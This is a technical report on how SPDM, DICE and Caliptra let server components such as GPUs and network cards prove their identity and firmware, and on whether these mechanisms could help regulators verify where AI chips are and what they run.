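# Component attestation in server platforms: SPDM, DICE, Caliptra and the governance of AI chips

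## Why servers check their own components

Component attestation is a way to establish which parts a server contains and what firmware each one booted. Firmware is the software, stored in or loaded into a part, that starts and runs it. A *component* here is any part of a server that runs its own firmware, such as a GPU, network card, switch or management controller. An *attestation* is a signed report from a component that proves its identity and records what it booted.

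Three open standards cover most of this checking. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) defines the messages exchanged during a check, DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) defines how a device gets its keys, and Caliptra is a design for the small block of hardware inside a chip that protects those keys. The standards were designed mostly to protect equipment on behalf of its owner. AI governance raises the harder question of whether the same mechanisms could show a government or another outsider which AI chips a data centre holds and what those chips are running.

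### The parts of one AI server

NVIDIA's DGX B200 is a server built around eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, from July 2026, has twenty-five entries with their own version numbers. The motherboard entries include the BMC (baseboard management controller), a small computer that manages the server remotely even when the server is off, and the BIOS, which starts the main processors. Each has a separate security chip beside it. The motherboard entries also cover programmable logic chips, six power supplies, two switches that route data between processors and cards, retimers that clean up the electrical signals between components, Ethernet adapters, solid-state drives, and a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a chip that stores keys and boot records. The GPU tray adds firmware for the GPUs, the switches that join them, and a second management controller,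 among others. An earlier edition, *Version 25.02.5*, also has entries for the high-speed network cards.

The listed parts come from nine companies, counting alternative suppliers of drives and power supplies. Updating the motherboard side one part at a time takes about 85 minutes, including about two minutes for each power supply.

Cloud operators run servers in large numbers and often configure them on demand. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, described the operators' worry in *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023). They need to know whether a network adapter still contains the firmware its manufacturer installed, and whether the memory controller has received the latest security patch. A purchase contract cannot answer either question, and before that document servers had no open, standard and automatic way to check.

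### A firmware update that never happened

Installing only firmware that the manufacturer has signed does not fully protect a server, as malware found in Iran illustrates.

The BMC in Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) servers is called iLO. It has its own processor, memory, storage and network connection. In December 2021 the Tehran security firm Amnpardaz reported malware, iLOBleed, that hid inside iLO firmware. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, the firm had investigated incidents going back to 2020, and the attackers had set the malware to wipe the servers' disks repeatedly. When an administrator tried to update the firmware, the malware blocked the update and showed a fake upgrade screen and then a new version number. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* describes a visible mistake by the attackers, who displayed the false version number 2.55 on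 pages that still had the older look of version 2.30.

The file that the administrator uploads in such a case may be genuine and have a valid signature. The signature shows who produced the file, but not whether the BMC ever ran it. The owner's only source for that was a web page that the malware controlled.

According to a customer in the HPE forum thread *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), HPE responded that it had patched the underlying flaw in 2017 and that customers should update. An Amnpardaz employee replied in the thread that updating would not solve the problem, because an infected controller would fake the update and an intruder could reinstall an older, vulnerable version on a clean one. The newer iLO 5 had a setting that refused older versions, but HPE shipped it switched off. The employee added that nobody then had a trusted way to verify a server's firmware directly,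 though Amnpardaz soon published a scanner to do so. Because infected firmware can falsify its own report, a trustworthy report has to come from something other than the firmware being checked.

### Hashes, signatures and two kinds of boot

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The common function SHA-384 produces 384 bits. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash, so a hash can be used to identify a file. A *measurement* is a hash of firmware or configuration that a device records to report later.

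A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that exactly that message was signed with the private key. Because this check identifies the key and not the device, a signature is evidence about a particular device only while that device alone holds the private key.

The checker relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a key belongs to a named holder, to know whose public key it is using. Certificates form chains. In the Open Compute Project's scheme, a manufacturer's certificate authority signs a certificate for each new device's identity key, and the device then uses that key to certify a second key, with which it signs its attestations. The checker follows the chain back to a root key it already trusts. Attestation depends heavily on the conduct of the certificate authority that signs for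 new chips, which this report calls the *provisioning authority*.

Some data must survive any firmware change, so chip makers store it in fuses, microscopic elements in the chip that the manufacturer can set once and nobody can change back. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for that root of trust, uses fuses to store the seed of the chip's unique secret, the data that authenticates its firmware, and version information for rejecting old releases.

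With these pieces, a device can start up in two ways, and most descriptions of attestation assume both. In *secure boot*, unchangeable code in the chip checks the signature on the first piece of firmware and refuses to run it if the signature is invalid. Each piece of firmware then checks the next in the same way. In *measured boot*, each stage hashes the next one, records the hash, and hands over control whatever the hash is.

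Secure boot blocks unsigned firmware, but it doesn't show an outsider which firmware was loaded. A three-year-old release with a known vulnerability passes if its signature is valid. Measured boot doesn't block any firmware, but it records what was loaded so that someone else can judge it. The Open Compute Project requires components to boot only signed firmware and also to report signed measurements. The signature check can fail too. Ivanov (2025), of the security firm Binarly, described flaws in the firmware validation of Supermicro's BMCs that let altered firmware through, in one case past the BMC's root of trust as well.

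A *root of trust* is the small part of a chip or board that everything else relies on to behave correctly and that nothing else checks. In both kinds of boot, the first code to run is part of the root of trust. If that code measures wrongly, every later report will also be wrong.

### Device, verifier and reference value

An attestation involves a device, a *verifier* that decides whether to trust it, and a *reference value*, the measurement that the verifier expects from approved firmware. In its simplest form the verifier sends a nonce *n*, a random number that it has never used before. The device, which holds a private key *k*, returns its measurement *m* and a signature

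*s* = Sign(*k*, *n* ‖ *m*),

where ‖ means that the two values stand one after the other. The verifier accepts the device if

1. the certificate chain for the device's public key leads to a root it trusts,
2. *s* is a valid signature over *n* ‖ *m* under that public key,
3. *n* is the number it has just sent, and
4. *m* equals a reference value.

The second test rejects a device that has copied a good device's certificates. Certificates are public, but copying them does not give the device *k*. The third test rejects a recording of an earlier, genuine answer. SPDM's actual messages carry more than this, but they are used for the same tests.

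Reference values usually come from the manufacturer. The Open Compute Project leaves the acceptance rule to the operator. The common rules it lists include a looser one, in which the verifier accepts whatever a device reports at first use and then watches for changes. This rule detects later tampering but not alterations made before delivery.

The verifier may run on the main processor, in a separate service or on a trusted BMC. After iLOBleed, using the BMC needs some care, because it would be checking other components while being a likely target itself. The verifier also needs to be able to act on the result, for example by admitting, repairing, isolating or disabling a device. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) says that a verifier adds nothing to security if it only logs results where nobody looks.

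### Where the three standards came from

DICE is the oldest. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, released it in September 2017 for small, cheap Internet of Things devices, in which a TPM is often impractical. Trusted Computing Group's *DICE* describes the aim as strong identity with "minimal silicon requirements". This turned out to suit components inside servers as well.

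SPDM came from the makers of servers and chips. Firmware Security's *DMTF releases Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) spec* (2019) recorded that DMTF, an association that writes standards for managing computer systems, had a draft by May 2019 and hoped other standards bodies would build on it. Version 1.0 followed that December. The contributors named in DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2019) worked for Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Cisco, Intel, AMD, Broadcom and similar firms, and none worked for a large cloud operator. The operators worked through the Open Compute Project, whose attestation document first appeared in November 2020 and has contributors from Microsoft, Google and Facebook. That document requires a signed challenge that SPDM leaves optional.

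By 2022, the bodies behind the PCI Express and CXL standards, which connect processors to devices, had adopted SPDM, according to the Linux Plumbers Conference slides *SPDM & Device Attestation*. The latest version DMTF had announced by October 2025 was 1.4 (DMTF, 2025). In February 2026, the SPDM specifications became an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

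Of the three, Caliptra is the one that cloud operators shaped from the start. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it at the Open Compute Project's summit in October 2022. In *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*, Microsoft's Russinovich presented it as a reusable open-source block for processors, GPUs and other accelerators. That December the project joined the CHIPS Alliance (2022), a Linux Foundation group that oversees the open-source code. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reported, from conversations with engineers, that Microsoft and Google seemed set to require it in the computing, networking and storage chips they buy. If they do, few suppliers will be able to avoid adopting it.

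In a chip that uses all three, Caliptra stores the secret, records the measurements, derives the keys by the DICE method and signs the answers that the chip sends as SPDM messages. But the standards do not depend on one another. A device can answer SPDM requests with a key obtained another way, and the Open Compute Project treats DICE as optional. In 2021 the two older bodies agreed in a joint work register to avoid writing conflicting standards (DMTF, 2021), and in September 2026 they announced a joint effort on device authentication.

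### Three adversaries

How much protection an attestation gives depends on who is trying to defeat it. A *remote software intruder* breaks in over a network or through the server's own operating system, without physically touching the machine, and can rewrite any firmware that software can reach. The iLOBleed attackers were probably intruders of this kind, although nobody has established how they first got in. A secret that no software can read and a first measurement that no software can alter are good defences against such intruders.

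The *supply-chain intermediary* has the hardware temporarily, in a factory, a warehouse or a reseller's workshop. They can swap a part, load other firmware, pass off a counterfeit or copy keys as the factory installs them. The Open Compute Project tells designers to assume that manufacturing networks are "fully compromised", and recommends auditing how many certificates the provisioning authority signs and how many parts the factory scraps. It also warns that somebody else could install a key for authorising updates before the first owner does.

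The owner and the verifier are on the same side against both of these, and they are often the same company. The Open Compute Project's design gives the owner control of updates and lets it add its own certificates to a device, or even replace the manufacturer's, which is sensible if the owner is the party to protect.

The *deceptive owner* holds the hardware and wants the verifier to believe something false about it. Work on the standards has covered parts of this case. Russinovich mentions threat models that restrict administrators with physical access. Customers who rent machines for confidential work want proof that does not depend on the operator's word. Caliptra's threat model covers an attacker who can reach every external pin of a chip, but not one who opens the package. The CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that a reasonably skilled physical attacker can get around a separate root-of-trust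 chip on a circuit board. The Trusted Computing Group concedes that an unexplained firmware hash means little to a customer if a state compels the cloud provider to deploy compromised software.

This third adversary is the central concern in chip governance. A company might tell a regulator that a thousand GPUs stand in one building after quietly selling half of them. It would have unlimited time with the hardware it kept, control the network between the chips and the regulator, and choose which device answers each request. It might not need to forge anything, because a genuine GPU somewhere else could answer. This is a *substitution attack*, which makes a verifier believe that a genuine, approved part is present or doing the work when another part is. All four tests in the simple exchange above can pass during such an attack.

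### Kinds of evidence

The evidence about these systems varies widely in kind and strength. A specification defines what a conforming device must do, but doesn't show whether any product conforms. A formal proof can rule out whole classes of attack on a protocol, but only within its model and assumptions. A code audit examines a real implementation for a limited time. NCC Group (2023), for instance, set out to check whether an attacker could bypass Caliptra's firmware validation and whether measurements could silently go missing. Any flaw that auditors find is real, but finding none is weaker evidence that the code is secure. A successful attack on a processor proves that the version tested can be broken with the equipment used. Manufacturers' documentation for deployed servers indicates which parts can attest today. Key leaks and smuggling cases are the only direct evidence of how the people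 and companies around the hardware behave, and this evidence covers only the cases that somebody caught.

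## How SPDM questions a component

The simple exchange of a nonce, a measurement and a signature leaves some practical problems. The two sides may support different algorithms, the verifier may not yet have the device's certificate, and an attacker on the link between them can alter any message that no signature covers. SPDM addresses these with a fixed sequence of messages. The *requester*, such as a BMC, starts the exchange, and the *responder*, such as a GPU or a network card, answers.

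In version 1.4 of the specification, which DMTF published in May 2025, a full check takes seven requests, each with its response.

| Request | What the requester receives | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| GET_VERSION | The SPDM versions the device supports | The two sides could interpret the same bytes differently |
| GET_CAPABILITIES | The optional functions the device supports | The requester would have to guess whether the device can sign |
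| NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS | The device's choice of hash and signature algorithms | The requester could not check the device's hashes and signatures |
| GET_DIGESTS | A hash of each certificate chain on the device | The requester would have to download the chain to notice a change, but would lose no security |
| GET_CERTIFICATE | A certificate chain | An attacker could present a key of its own as the device's |
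| CHALLENGE | A signature over a fresh nonce and the conversation so far | Anyone who had copied the certificates could pose as the device |
| GET_MEASUREMENTS | The device's measurements, signed on request | A genuine device with altered firmware could pass |

### Agreeing on terms

GET_VERSION always uses the version 1.0 message format so that old and new devices can communicate. The requester then picks a version that it and the device both support, normally the latest. GET_VERSION also resets the connection, so the device discards everything from earlier exchanges and ends any open sessions with that requester.

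In its capabilities response, the device reports whether it can answer a challenge and whether it returns measurements with a signature, without one or not at all. It also reports the size of its message buffer, which can be as small as 42 bytes. The requester sends a list of the algorithms it supports, and the device picks one of each kind. In DMTF's example, the requester supports SHA-384 and SHA3-384 and the device supports SHA-256 and SHA-384, so the device picks SHA-384.

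These first six messages are unsigned and prove nothing by themselves. An attacker who controls the link could delete the newest version or the strongest algorithm from a list to push both sides towards a weaker one. The two sides cannot detect this *downgrade attack* until the device signs something.

### The challenge

A certificate chain may be too long for one message, so the requester first asks for hashes of the chains. It can skip the download if a hash matches a chain it stored earlier.

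Since anyone can copy certificates, the challenge tests whether the device holds the private key. The requester sends a 32-byte nonce and names a certificate chain. The device returns a hash of that chain, a 32-byte nonce of its own and a signature. The device's nonce prevents the requester from choosing every byte of the signed message, which might let it trick the device into signing a statement useful for some other purpose. The requester can also ask for a single hash of all the device's measurements, which is enough to check the firmware if the verifier knows the expected value.

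### What the signature covers

The device signs a record of the conversation, the *transcript*, and not just the nonce. For a challenge, the transcript is

*M* = *A* ‖ *B* ‖ *C*,

where *A* is the six opening messages, *B* is whatever requests and responses about digests and certificates the two sides exchanged, and *C* is the challenge and its response without the signature. Each side builds the transcript from the messages it sent and received. The device computes a signature over the hash of its copy, *M*₁, and the requester checks that signature against its own copy, *M*₂. If anyone altered a message on the way, *M*₁ and *M*₂ differ and the check fails.

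The nonce in *C* prevents replay, as in the simple exchange. It is 32 random bytes, so the chance that a new nonce matches a particular old one is 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Signing the transcript also lets the requester detect a downgrade. If a device offers versions 1.2 and 1.4 and an attacker removes 1.4 from the response, the device signs a transcript that lists both versions. The requester's transcript lists only 1.2, so the signature does not verify.

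This protection works only if the requester offers only secure signature algorithms and requires a signature. An attacker who can forge signatures under a weak algorithm can also sign the altered transcript. An attacker could also edit the capabilities response so that the device appears unable to sign. Under SPDM's rules, a requester does not ask such a device for signed measurements, so a requester that doesn't require a signature would continue without one and never detect the edit.

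### Reading the measurements

GET_MEASUREMENTS can ask how many measurements a device has, or for one of them, or for all. A request for a signature includes a new nonce. Because signing is slow on small devices, the requester can send several requests without signatures and ask for one on the last. That signature covers

*L* = *A* ‖ request₁ ‖ response₁ ‖ … ‖ requestₙ ‖ responseₙ.

If the requester sends any other kind of message in the middle, both sides restart the record, and the final signature no longer covers the earlier measurements. DMTF therefore advises requesters not to use any measurement until they have verified the signature. It also recommends completing a challenge first, because *L* leaves out the messages in which the device sent its certificates.

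Each measurement arrives in a *measurement block*. The block starts with four bytes: one for an index number, one for the format and two for the size. In DMTF's own format, the next byte gives the type of measurement and whether the value is a hash or the raw data, and two more bytes give the value's length. A block with a SHA-384 hash is therefore 4 + 3 + 48 = 55 bytes long. Version 1.4 of SPDM defines eleven types of measurement.

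| Type | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unchangeable code in the chip |
| 1 | Firmware that can change |
| 2 | Hardware configuration |
| 3 | Firmware configuration |
| 4 | Manifest (a description of the other measurements) in a device-specific format |
| 5 | Debug and operating mode |
| 6 | Firmware version number |
| 7 | Security version number, a counter that the manufacturer raises when it fixes a security flaw |
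| 8 | Hash-extend measurement |
| 9 | Information without security significance, such as boot progress |
| 10 | Manifest in a format set by a named standards body or vendor |

A hash-extend measurement condenses a series of events into one value. It starts as *H*₀ = 0, and for each new item *d* the device computes

*H*ᵢ = hash(*H*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *d*ᵢ).

The final value depends on all the items and their order, so firmware that runs later cannot remove an earlier item undetected. A separate log lists the items, and the verifier can repeat the calculation to check that the log is complete.

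Type 5 is particularly useful to a suspicious verifier because it can report on *invasive debug mode*, which gives access that may expose or change a device's keys and firmware. DMTF advises against trusting a device in this mode. The block can report whether the mode is active now, has been active since the last reset, and has been active since the device left manufacturing. Devices do not have to support all three reports.

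The index numbers are much less uniform than the types. DMTF fixes the meaning of only two, 253 for the manifest and 254 for the device mode. Manufacturers can assign 1 to 239 as they like, so index 3 may be a boot loader on one card and a configuration file on another. The specification also does not define the contents of manifests. A verifier therefore needs information from each manufacturer to interpret a response, even before it looks for reference values.

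### Who decides whether to trust the device

SPDM has no message for accepting or rejecting a device. The specification supplies information for enforcing a security policy but "does not specify individual policy decisions", so the verifier alone decides whether to accept the device.

The verifier has to compare the measurements with reference values, but it also has to decide whether the security version number is high enough and whether to accept a device that was once opened for debugging. Two verifiers can receive the same response and reach opposite conclusions while both comply with SPDM. A government that relied on SPDM would have to write its own rules for these decisions or accept someone else's.

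### Certificate slots

A device stores its certificate chains in up to eight *slots*. Slot 0 is the default and must hold a valid chain once the device has left a trusted environment such as the factory. Other companies in the supply chain, or the owner's administrators, can fill slots 1 to 7. A cloud operator could, for example, add a certificate showing that it had inspected a card and accepted it into its fleet.

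The chains come in three forms:

- In the *device certificate* model, the last certificate in the chain belongs to the device's permanent key, and that key signs the responses.
- In the *alias certificate* model, the permanent key signs one or more further certificates that the device creates for itself. Their keys may depend on the firmware, which is how DICE fits into SPDM.
- The *generic certificate* model is available only in slots 1 to 7, and SPDM sets almost no rules for what such a certificate says about the device. A verifier should not take one as proof of hardware identity without knowing who issued it and why.

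A manufacturer can also skip certificates and load the device's public key into the requester in a trusted environment. This suits two components that communicate only with each other, but it leaves an outsider with no certificate chain to check.

DMTF acknowledges that SPDM's security depends on identities that are hard to change, remove or copy. But the specification does not cover how keys are generated or installed, and it strongly recommends, but does not require, a different key for each device. If a manufacturer put the same key in a thousand cards, each card could pass a challenge, and a verifier could not use the keys to count the cards.

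DMTF recommends that the device's certificate in slot 0 remain valid until the end of the year 9999, because an expired certificate could make working hardware fail its checks. Expiry dates therefore offer little help if a key leaks, and a verifier must be told some other way to stop trusting the key.

### Secure sessions and mutual authentication

A challenge authenticates the device at one moment, but later messages on the same link could come from something else. A *secure session* gives both sides secret keys to encrypt or authenticate later messages, which ties those messages to the device that proved its identity.

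The usual method is a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. The requester generates a temporary secret *a* and sends the public value *g*ᵃ, and the device generates *b* and sends *g*ᵇ. Both can then compute *g*ᵃᵇ, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly do from the public values. The device signs a transcript that includes both public values, so an attacker in the middle cannot replace them with its own. The final messages, FINISH and its response, confirm that both sides have derived the same keys. DMTF treats this exchange as equivalent to a challenge for authenticating the device, and the device can include its measurement summary in the signed response.

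A device's firmware can change while a session is open. When the requester sets up the session, it chooses whether such an update must end the session or the device may decide. A cautious verifier would require the session to end, because otherwise it could go on trusting a session with firmware it had never checked.

The alternative is a *pre-shared key*, a secret that both sides already have. It suits parts too simple for certificates. DMTF asks for at least 128 bits and recommends 256. The device does not have to store the key, because it can derive it from a secret in its fuses and a value that the requester sends. However, a response authenticated this way is poor evidence for an outsider, because the requester holds the same key and could have fabricated the response.

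In *mutual authentication*, the device also checks the requester. For example, a network card might require proof that it is talking to the server's real BMC before it accepts new settings. The requester then presents its own certificate chain and signs the transcript. Earlier versions of SPDM allowed this as part of an ordinary challenge, but DMTF has since deprecated that method and directs new designs to authenticate the requester during session setup.

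### The links that carry SPDM

SPDM defines messages, and separate documents called *bindings* specify how to carry them over particular links. DMTF's *libspdm*, the open-source reference implementation, supports bindings for MCTP, storage devices and TCP, among others. MCTP (Management Component Transport Protocol) carries management messages inside a server, for instance between a BMC and a card, and TCP carries most internet traffic. In *Updates On SPDM Specifications*, Hilland and Henning (2025) argued for a single method that works with any underlying technology, because it costs less and improves security.

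Because of this flexibility, an outside verifier could exchange the same messages with a GPU through a chain of intermediaries, and the signature would still be valid. A valid signature therefore gives no evidence of the route the messages took or where the device is. SPDM's time limits don't provide that evidence either. A device has a tenth of a second to answer simple requests, which is long enough for a message to travel far beyond the building. For cryptographic requests, the device specifies its own limit and can request more time.

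### What a compliant device may leave out

Nearly everything described so far is optional. A responder has to support only the version, capabilities and algorithms responses and an error message. A network card could therefore comply with SPDM without having a certificate, answering a challenge or reporting any measurements. A buyer can't tell from "supports SPDM" on a data sheet whether the part can attest.

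The Open Compute Project's attestation document is a *profile*, a set of narrower rules on top of the general standard. It requires signatures, so a device that returns unsigned measurements complies with SPDM but fails the profile. Its two levels of keys correspond to the alias certificate model, and the owner's certificates go in the extra slots.

A regulator could build on the profile but would need to add requirements, such as a unique key in every chip and a common meaning for the measurement indexes.

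### Five versions and the move to post-quantum algorithms

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2019 | Device authentication and measurements |
| 1.1 | July 2020 | Secure sessions and mutual authentication |
| 1.2 | November 2021 | Installation of certificates, and splitting of large messages |
| 1.3 | April 2023 | Several keys for one algorithm, notifications of changes, and logs for hash-extend measurements |
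| 1.4 | May 2025 | Post-quantum algorithms and support for larger certificate chains |

Devices with different minor versions of SPDM can work together, but they can use only the older version's functions. Older versions will probably stay in use for years, and DMTF released version 1.2.4, a corrected edition of 1.2, in October 2025. The newest version libspdm lists is 1.4.0. ISO/IEC 25706, the international standard of February 2026, adopts a collection of SPDM documents and covers measurements, mutual authentication and secure sessions.

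The main change in version 1.4 is the addition of cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out a private key from its public key under RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the methods that SPDM signatures had relied on. An attacker could then impersonate any device whose certificate they had seen. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) lists three replacements: ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures, and ML-KEM in place of Diffie–Hellman for setting up a session. According to StorageNewsletter's *Industry Standards Groups Advance Security with SPDM Standard*, DMTF and five partner bodies, including those behind PCI Express and CXL, announced that the change aligns SPDM with CNSA 2.0, the US National Security Agency's suite of approved algorithms.

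The new post-quantum signatures are much larger. A signature made with the common elliptic-curve algorithm ECDSA P-384 takes 96 bytes. An ML-DSA signature takes between 2,420 and 4,627 bytes, depending on the security level, and an SLH-DSA signature between 7,856 and 49,856. Every certificate in a chain also has a signature, so two certificates with the largest SLH-DSA signatures would exceed the 65,535 bytes that SPDM's older length fields can express. Version 1.4 adds longer fields for this reason. A small controller on a slow management bus may still have trouble storing and sending this much data.

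SPDM 1.4 does not support *hybrid* signatures, which combine an old and a new algorithm so that an attacker has to break both. The device signs with only one algorithm per connection, so operators have to choose between an older algorithm that a quantum computer could break and a newer one that has been studied for less time, or run the check twice on a device that has keys for both.

Updating a device's firmware to support SPDM 1.4 also leaves its permanent identity key unchanged. A GPU that left the factory with only an elliptic-curve key would therefore need a new key, and a new certificate from someone the verifier trusts, before it could give a post-quantum proof of its identity.

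## How DICE ties a chip's keys to its firmware

SPDM does not define where a device's private key comes from or which firmware can use it. If a network card had a single signing key that any firmware on the card could use, malware could sign the hash of the clean firmware it had replaced, and the verifier would accept the report. DICE prevents this by giving each stage of firmware keys that depend on its own hash, and by having the previous stage measure that firmware and sign the result.

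### A secret for every layer

DICE treats a device's firmware as a series of *layers*, numbered from 0 in the order they start. A small engine in the chip runs before any of them at every reset. Only this engine can read the *unique device secret* (UDS), which the manufacturer sets in the chip. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) requires each chip's UDS to be statistically unique and unrelated to any other.

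The engine hashes layer 0 and combines the hash with the UDS. The result is the first *compound device identifier* (CDI), which is a secret despite its name:

CDI₀ = HMAC(UDS, H(*F*₀)).

Here *F*₀ is the firmware of layer 0 and H is a hash function such as SHA-384. HMAC, a keyed hash function, turns a secret key and a message, in this case the UDS and H(*F*₀), into a fixed-length value. Nobody can feasibly compute that value without the key, or recover the key from it.

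Manufacturers may use the simpler formula H(UDS ‖ H(*F*₀)) instead, because no other device has to repeat the calculation. HMAC is stronger, however. The Trusted Computing Group rates the strength of HMAC at the full length of its output and the strength of a plain hash at about half, which for SHA-384 gives 384 bits and about 192 bits. A short UDS lowers the maximum strength of every key that depends on it.

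Each layer then does for the next what the engine did for layer 0, as Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2020) describes. It combines its own CDI with the next layer's measurement and passes on the result. With HMAC, the calculation is

CDIₙ₊₁ = HMAC(CDIₙ, H(*F*ₙ₊₁)),

where *n* is the number of the current layer. A key-generation function turns each CDI into a key pair:

(*K*ₙ, *PK*ₙ) = KeyGen(CDIₙ),

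where *K*ₙ is the private key and *PK*ₙ the public key. The same CDI always gives the same pair, so a device that boots the same firmware can recreate its keys without storing them. Caliptra uses a longer series of keys built on the same principle.

Earlier editions of the hardware specification called layer 0 the *first mutable code*. The current term is *first measured code*, because some chips hold layer 0 in read-only memory, where it cannot change.

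### What one changed byte does

Take a network card with three layers: a boot loader (layer 0), an operating system (layer 1) and a program that answers SPDM requests (layer 2). Somebody changes one byte of the operating system, which turns *F*₁ into *F*₁′.

| Layer | CDI before | CDI after | Key pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, boot loader | HMAC(UDS, H(*F*₀)) | HMAC(UDS, H(*F*₀)) | Same |
| 1, operating system | HMAC(CDI₀, H(*F*₁)) | HMAC(CDI₀, H(*F*₁′)) | New |
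| 2, SPDM program | HMAC(CDI₁, H(*F*₂)) | HMAC(CDI₁′, H(*F*₂)) | New |

The SPDM program gets new keys even though its own code is the same, because its CDI depends on the operating system's CDI. The altered operating system cannot recreate the old keys, because it would need the old CDI₁, which layer 0 computes only when it measures the original *F*₁.

The verifier never sees a CDI. It receives three certificates, each with a public key and a measurement.

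| Certificate for | Signer | Public key | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | Manufacturer | *PK*₀, same | H(*F*₀), same |
| Layer 1 | Layer 0, with *K*₀ | *PK*₁′, new | H(*F*₁′), new |
| Layer 2 | Layer 1, with *K*₁′ | *PK*₂′, new | H(*F*₂), same |

All three signatures are valid, so the card still proves which device it is. The alteration appears only in H(*F*₁′), which matches no reference value. DICE does not stop the altered system from running, because a layer can compute the next layer's secret and certificate without checking that the next layer is approved.

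A change to the boot loader would alter *K*₀ itself. The manufacturer's certificate covers only the old *PK*₀, so the card could no longer present a valid certificate chain to the verifier.

### How each layer certifies the next

The device itself issues every certificate after the first, with one layer acting as a small certificate authority for the next. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG DICE Concise Evidence Binding for SPDM* (2024) writes such a certificate as [*PK*ₙ₊₁]*K*ₙ, meaning that layer *n* signs the public key of layer *n* + 1. Devices without a secure clock can issue certificates that never expire. They either make new ones at every boot or keep the old ones until the firmware changes.

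A measurement is only as reliable as the layer that took it. If *F*₁′ is malware, it can certify any hash for layer 2, including the hash of a clean program that is not running. The verifier should therefore start with the manufacturer's certificate and work upwards. If H(*F*₁′) fails the check, the verifier cannot trust H(*F*₂), even if it recognizes that hash.

The pair (*K*₀, *PK*₀) is the device's long-term identity. If the manufacturer certifies the pair, it can serve as the *IDevID*, the permanent identity key. An owner can certify an *LDevID*, an identity key that the owner can later renew. In an example from the Trusted Computing Group, the chip's manufacturer, the server maker and a reseller each certify the same *PK*₀ and put their certificates in different SPDM slots. Anyone counting cards by their certificates would have to count distinct device keys, or they could count one card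 three times.

The manufacturer has to choose how permanent this identity is. If layer 0 is in read-only memory, *K*₀ stays the same for the life of the chip, but nobody can patch layer 0. If layer 0 can change, every update to it gives the device a new identity that needs a new certificate.

DICE does not measure the engine below layer 0. Some chips let the manufacturer update this engine through a secure process, but the Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that the CDI does not reflect such an update. A verifier has to trust the manufacturer's control of that process, because a bad update would not appear in any measurement.

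### What a layer must erase

The engine must block access to the UDS before layer 0 starts, and the block must last until the next reset. For example, a chip can use memory that allows only one read per boot, or run the engine on a separate security processor. The engine also erases any remnants of the UDS from working memory. While a debug port is open, any attempt to read the UDS must fail or return an unrelated value such as all zeros, so the chip cannot derive its normal keys.

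Once each later layer has computed the next CDI and certified the next key, it should likewise erase its own CDI and anything later code could use to recompute it. It must also erase its private key or leave it where later firmware cannot use it, since that key can sign certificates.

Suppose the boot loader leaves CDI₀ in memory and malware in the operating system finds it. The malware looks up the published hash of the clean operating system and computes

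CDI₁ = HMAC(CDI₀, H(*F*₁)).

This is the same secret that the clean system would have received, so the malware can derive *K*₁ and present a chain in which every measurement is correct. It can also send CDI₀ to another computer, which can then answer as the card. A fresh nonce doesn't prevent this, because the other computer has the real keys.

The original design relied on every layer's firmware to handle its secret correctly. Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification secures sensitive information while enhancing device performance* (2025) announced an alternative, the DICE Protection Environment, which handles these secrets in isolation from the firmware. A bug in a firmware layer should then be less likely to expose a CDI. Researchers have also built a DICE implementation with a formal proof, but that proof is not evidence about a vendor's own code.

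### Firmware hashes, versions and debug flags

The measurements in these certificates need a format that verifiers can read. Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2024) defines one, a certificate extension with the name DiceTcbInfo. It has eleven fields, all optional. They include

- the vendor and model associated with the measurement,
- the layer number,
- one or more firmware hashes, each with the algorithm that produced it,
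- the firmware's version and security version number, and
- flags for conditions such as debugging, recovery mode or incomplete configuration.

The specification recommends marking the extension as critical, so that a verifier that cannot interpret it must reject the certificate. Any input to the CDI that could change must also appear in the extension. Otherwise, a device's keys could change for a reason the verifier could not determine.

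A debug flag of 1 means that somebody can debug the layer. A flag of 0 means that nobody can, but only if the verifier is supposed to read that flag. A second field, the *flags mask*, marks which flags to read, and if it is absent, all the flags count. If the mask is present and its debug bit is 0, the debugging state is unknown, and a verifier that ignored the mask could accept the device as locked.

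The previous layer sets these flags, so they too are reliable only if that layer is trustworthy. The previous layer can also withhold the CDI when something is abnormal, which leaves the next layer without its usual keys.

A newer version of the architecture, Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), was in public review in July 2026. This draft carries a warning not to design products from it. It adds *integrity registers*, named lists of hashes that can record a series of boot events or updates made while the device runs. It also requires that the CDI and the reported evidence change only together.

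The same draft covers devices that cannot recreate their keys at every boot. The US government's FIPS 140-3 standard requires keys to come from an approved random generator, and some devices cannot restart their generator from the same state. Such a device can generate a key once and store it encrypted under a second key that depends on the CDI. Altered firmware gets a different CDI, so it cannot decrypt the stored key.

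### DICE evidence inside SPDM

In a component that uses both standards, one DICE layer answers SPDM requests. The certificates describe that layer and those below it. The layer may also measure other things, such as configuration files, which it reports in SPDM's measurement blocks. A verifier needs both the certificates and the measurement blocks for a complete account of the device.

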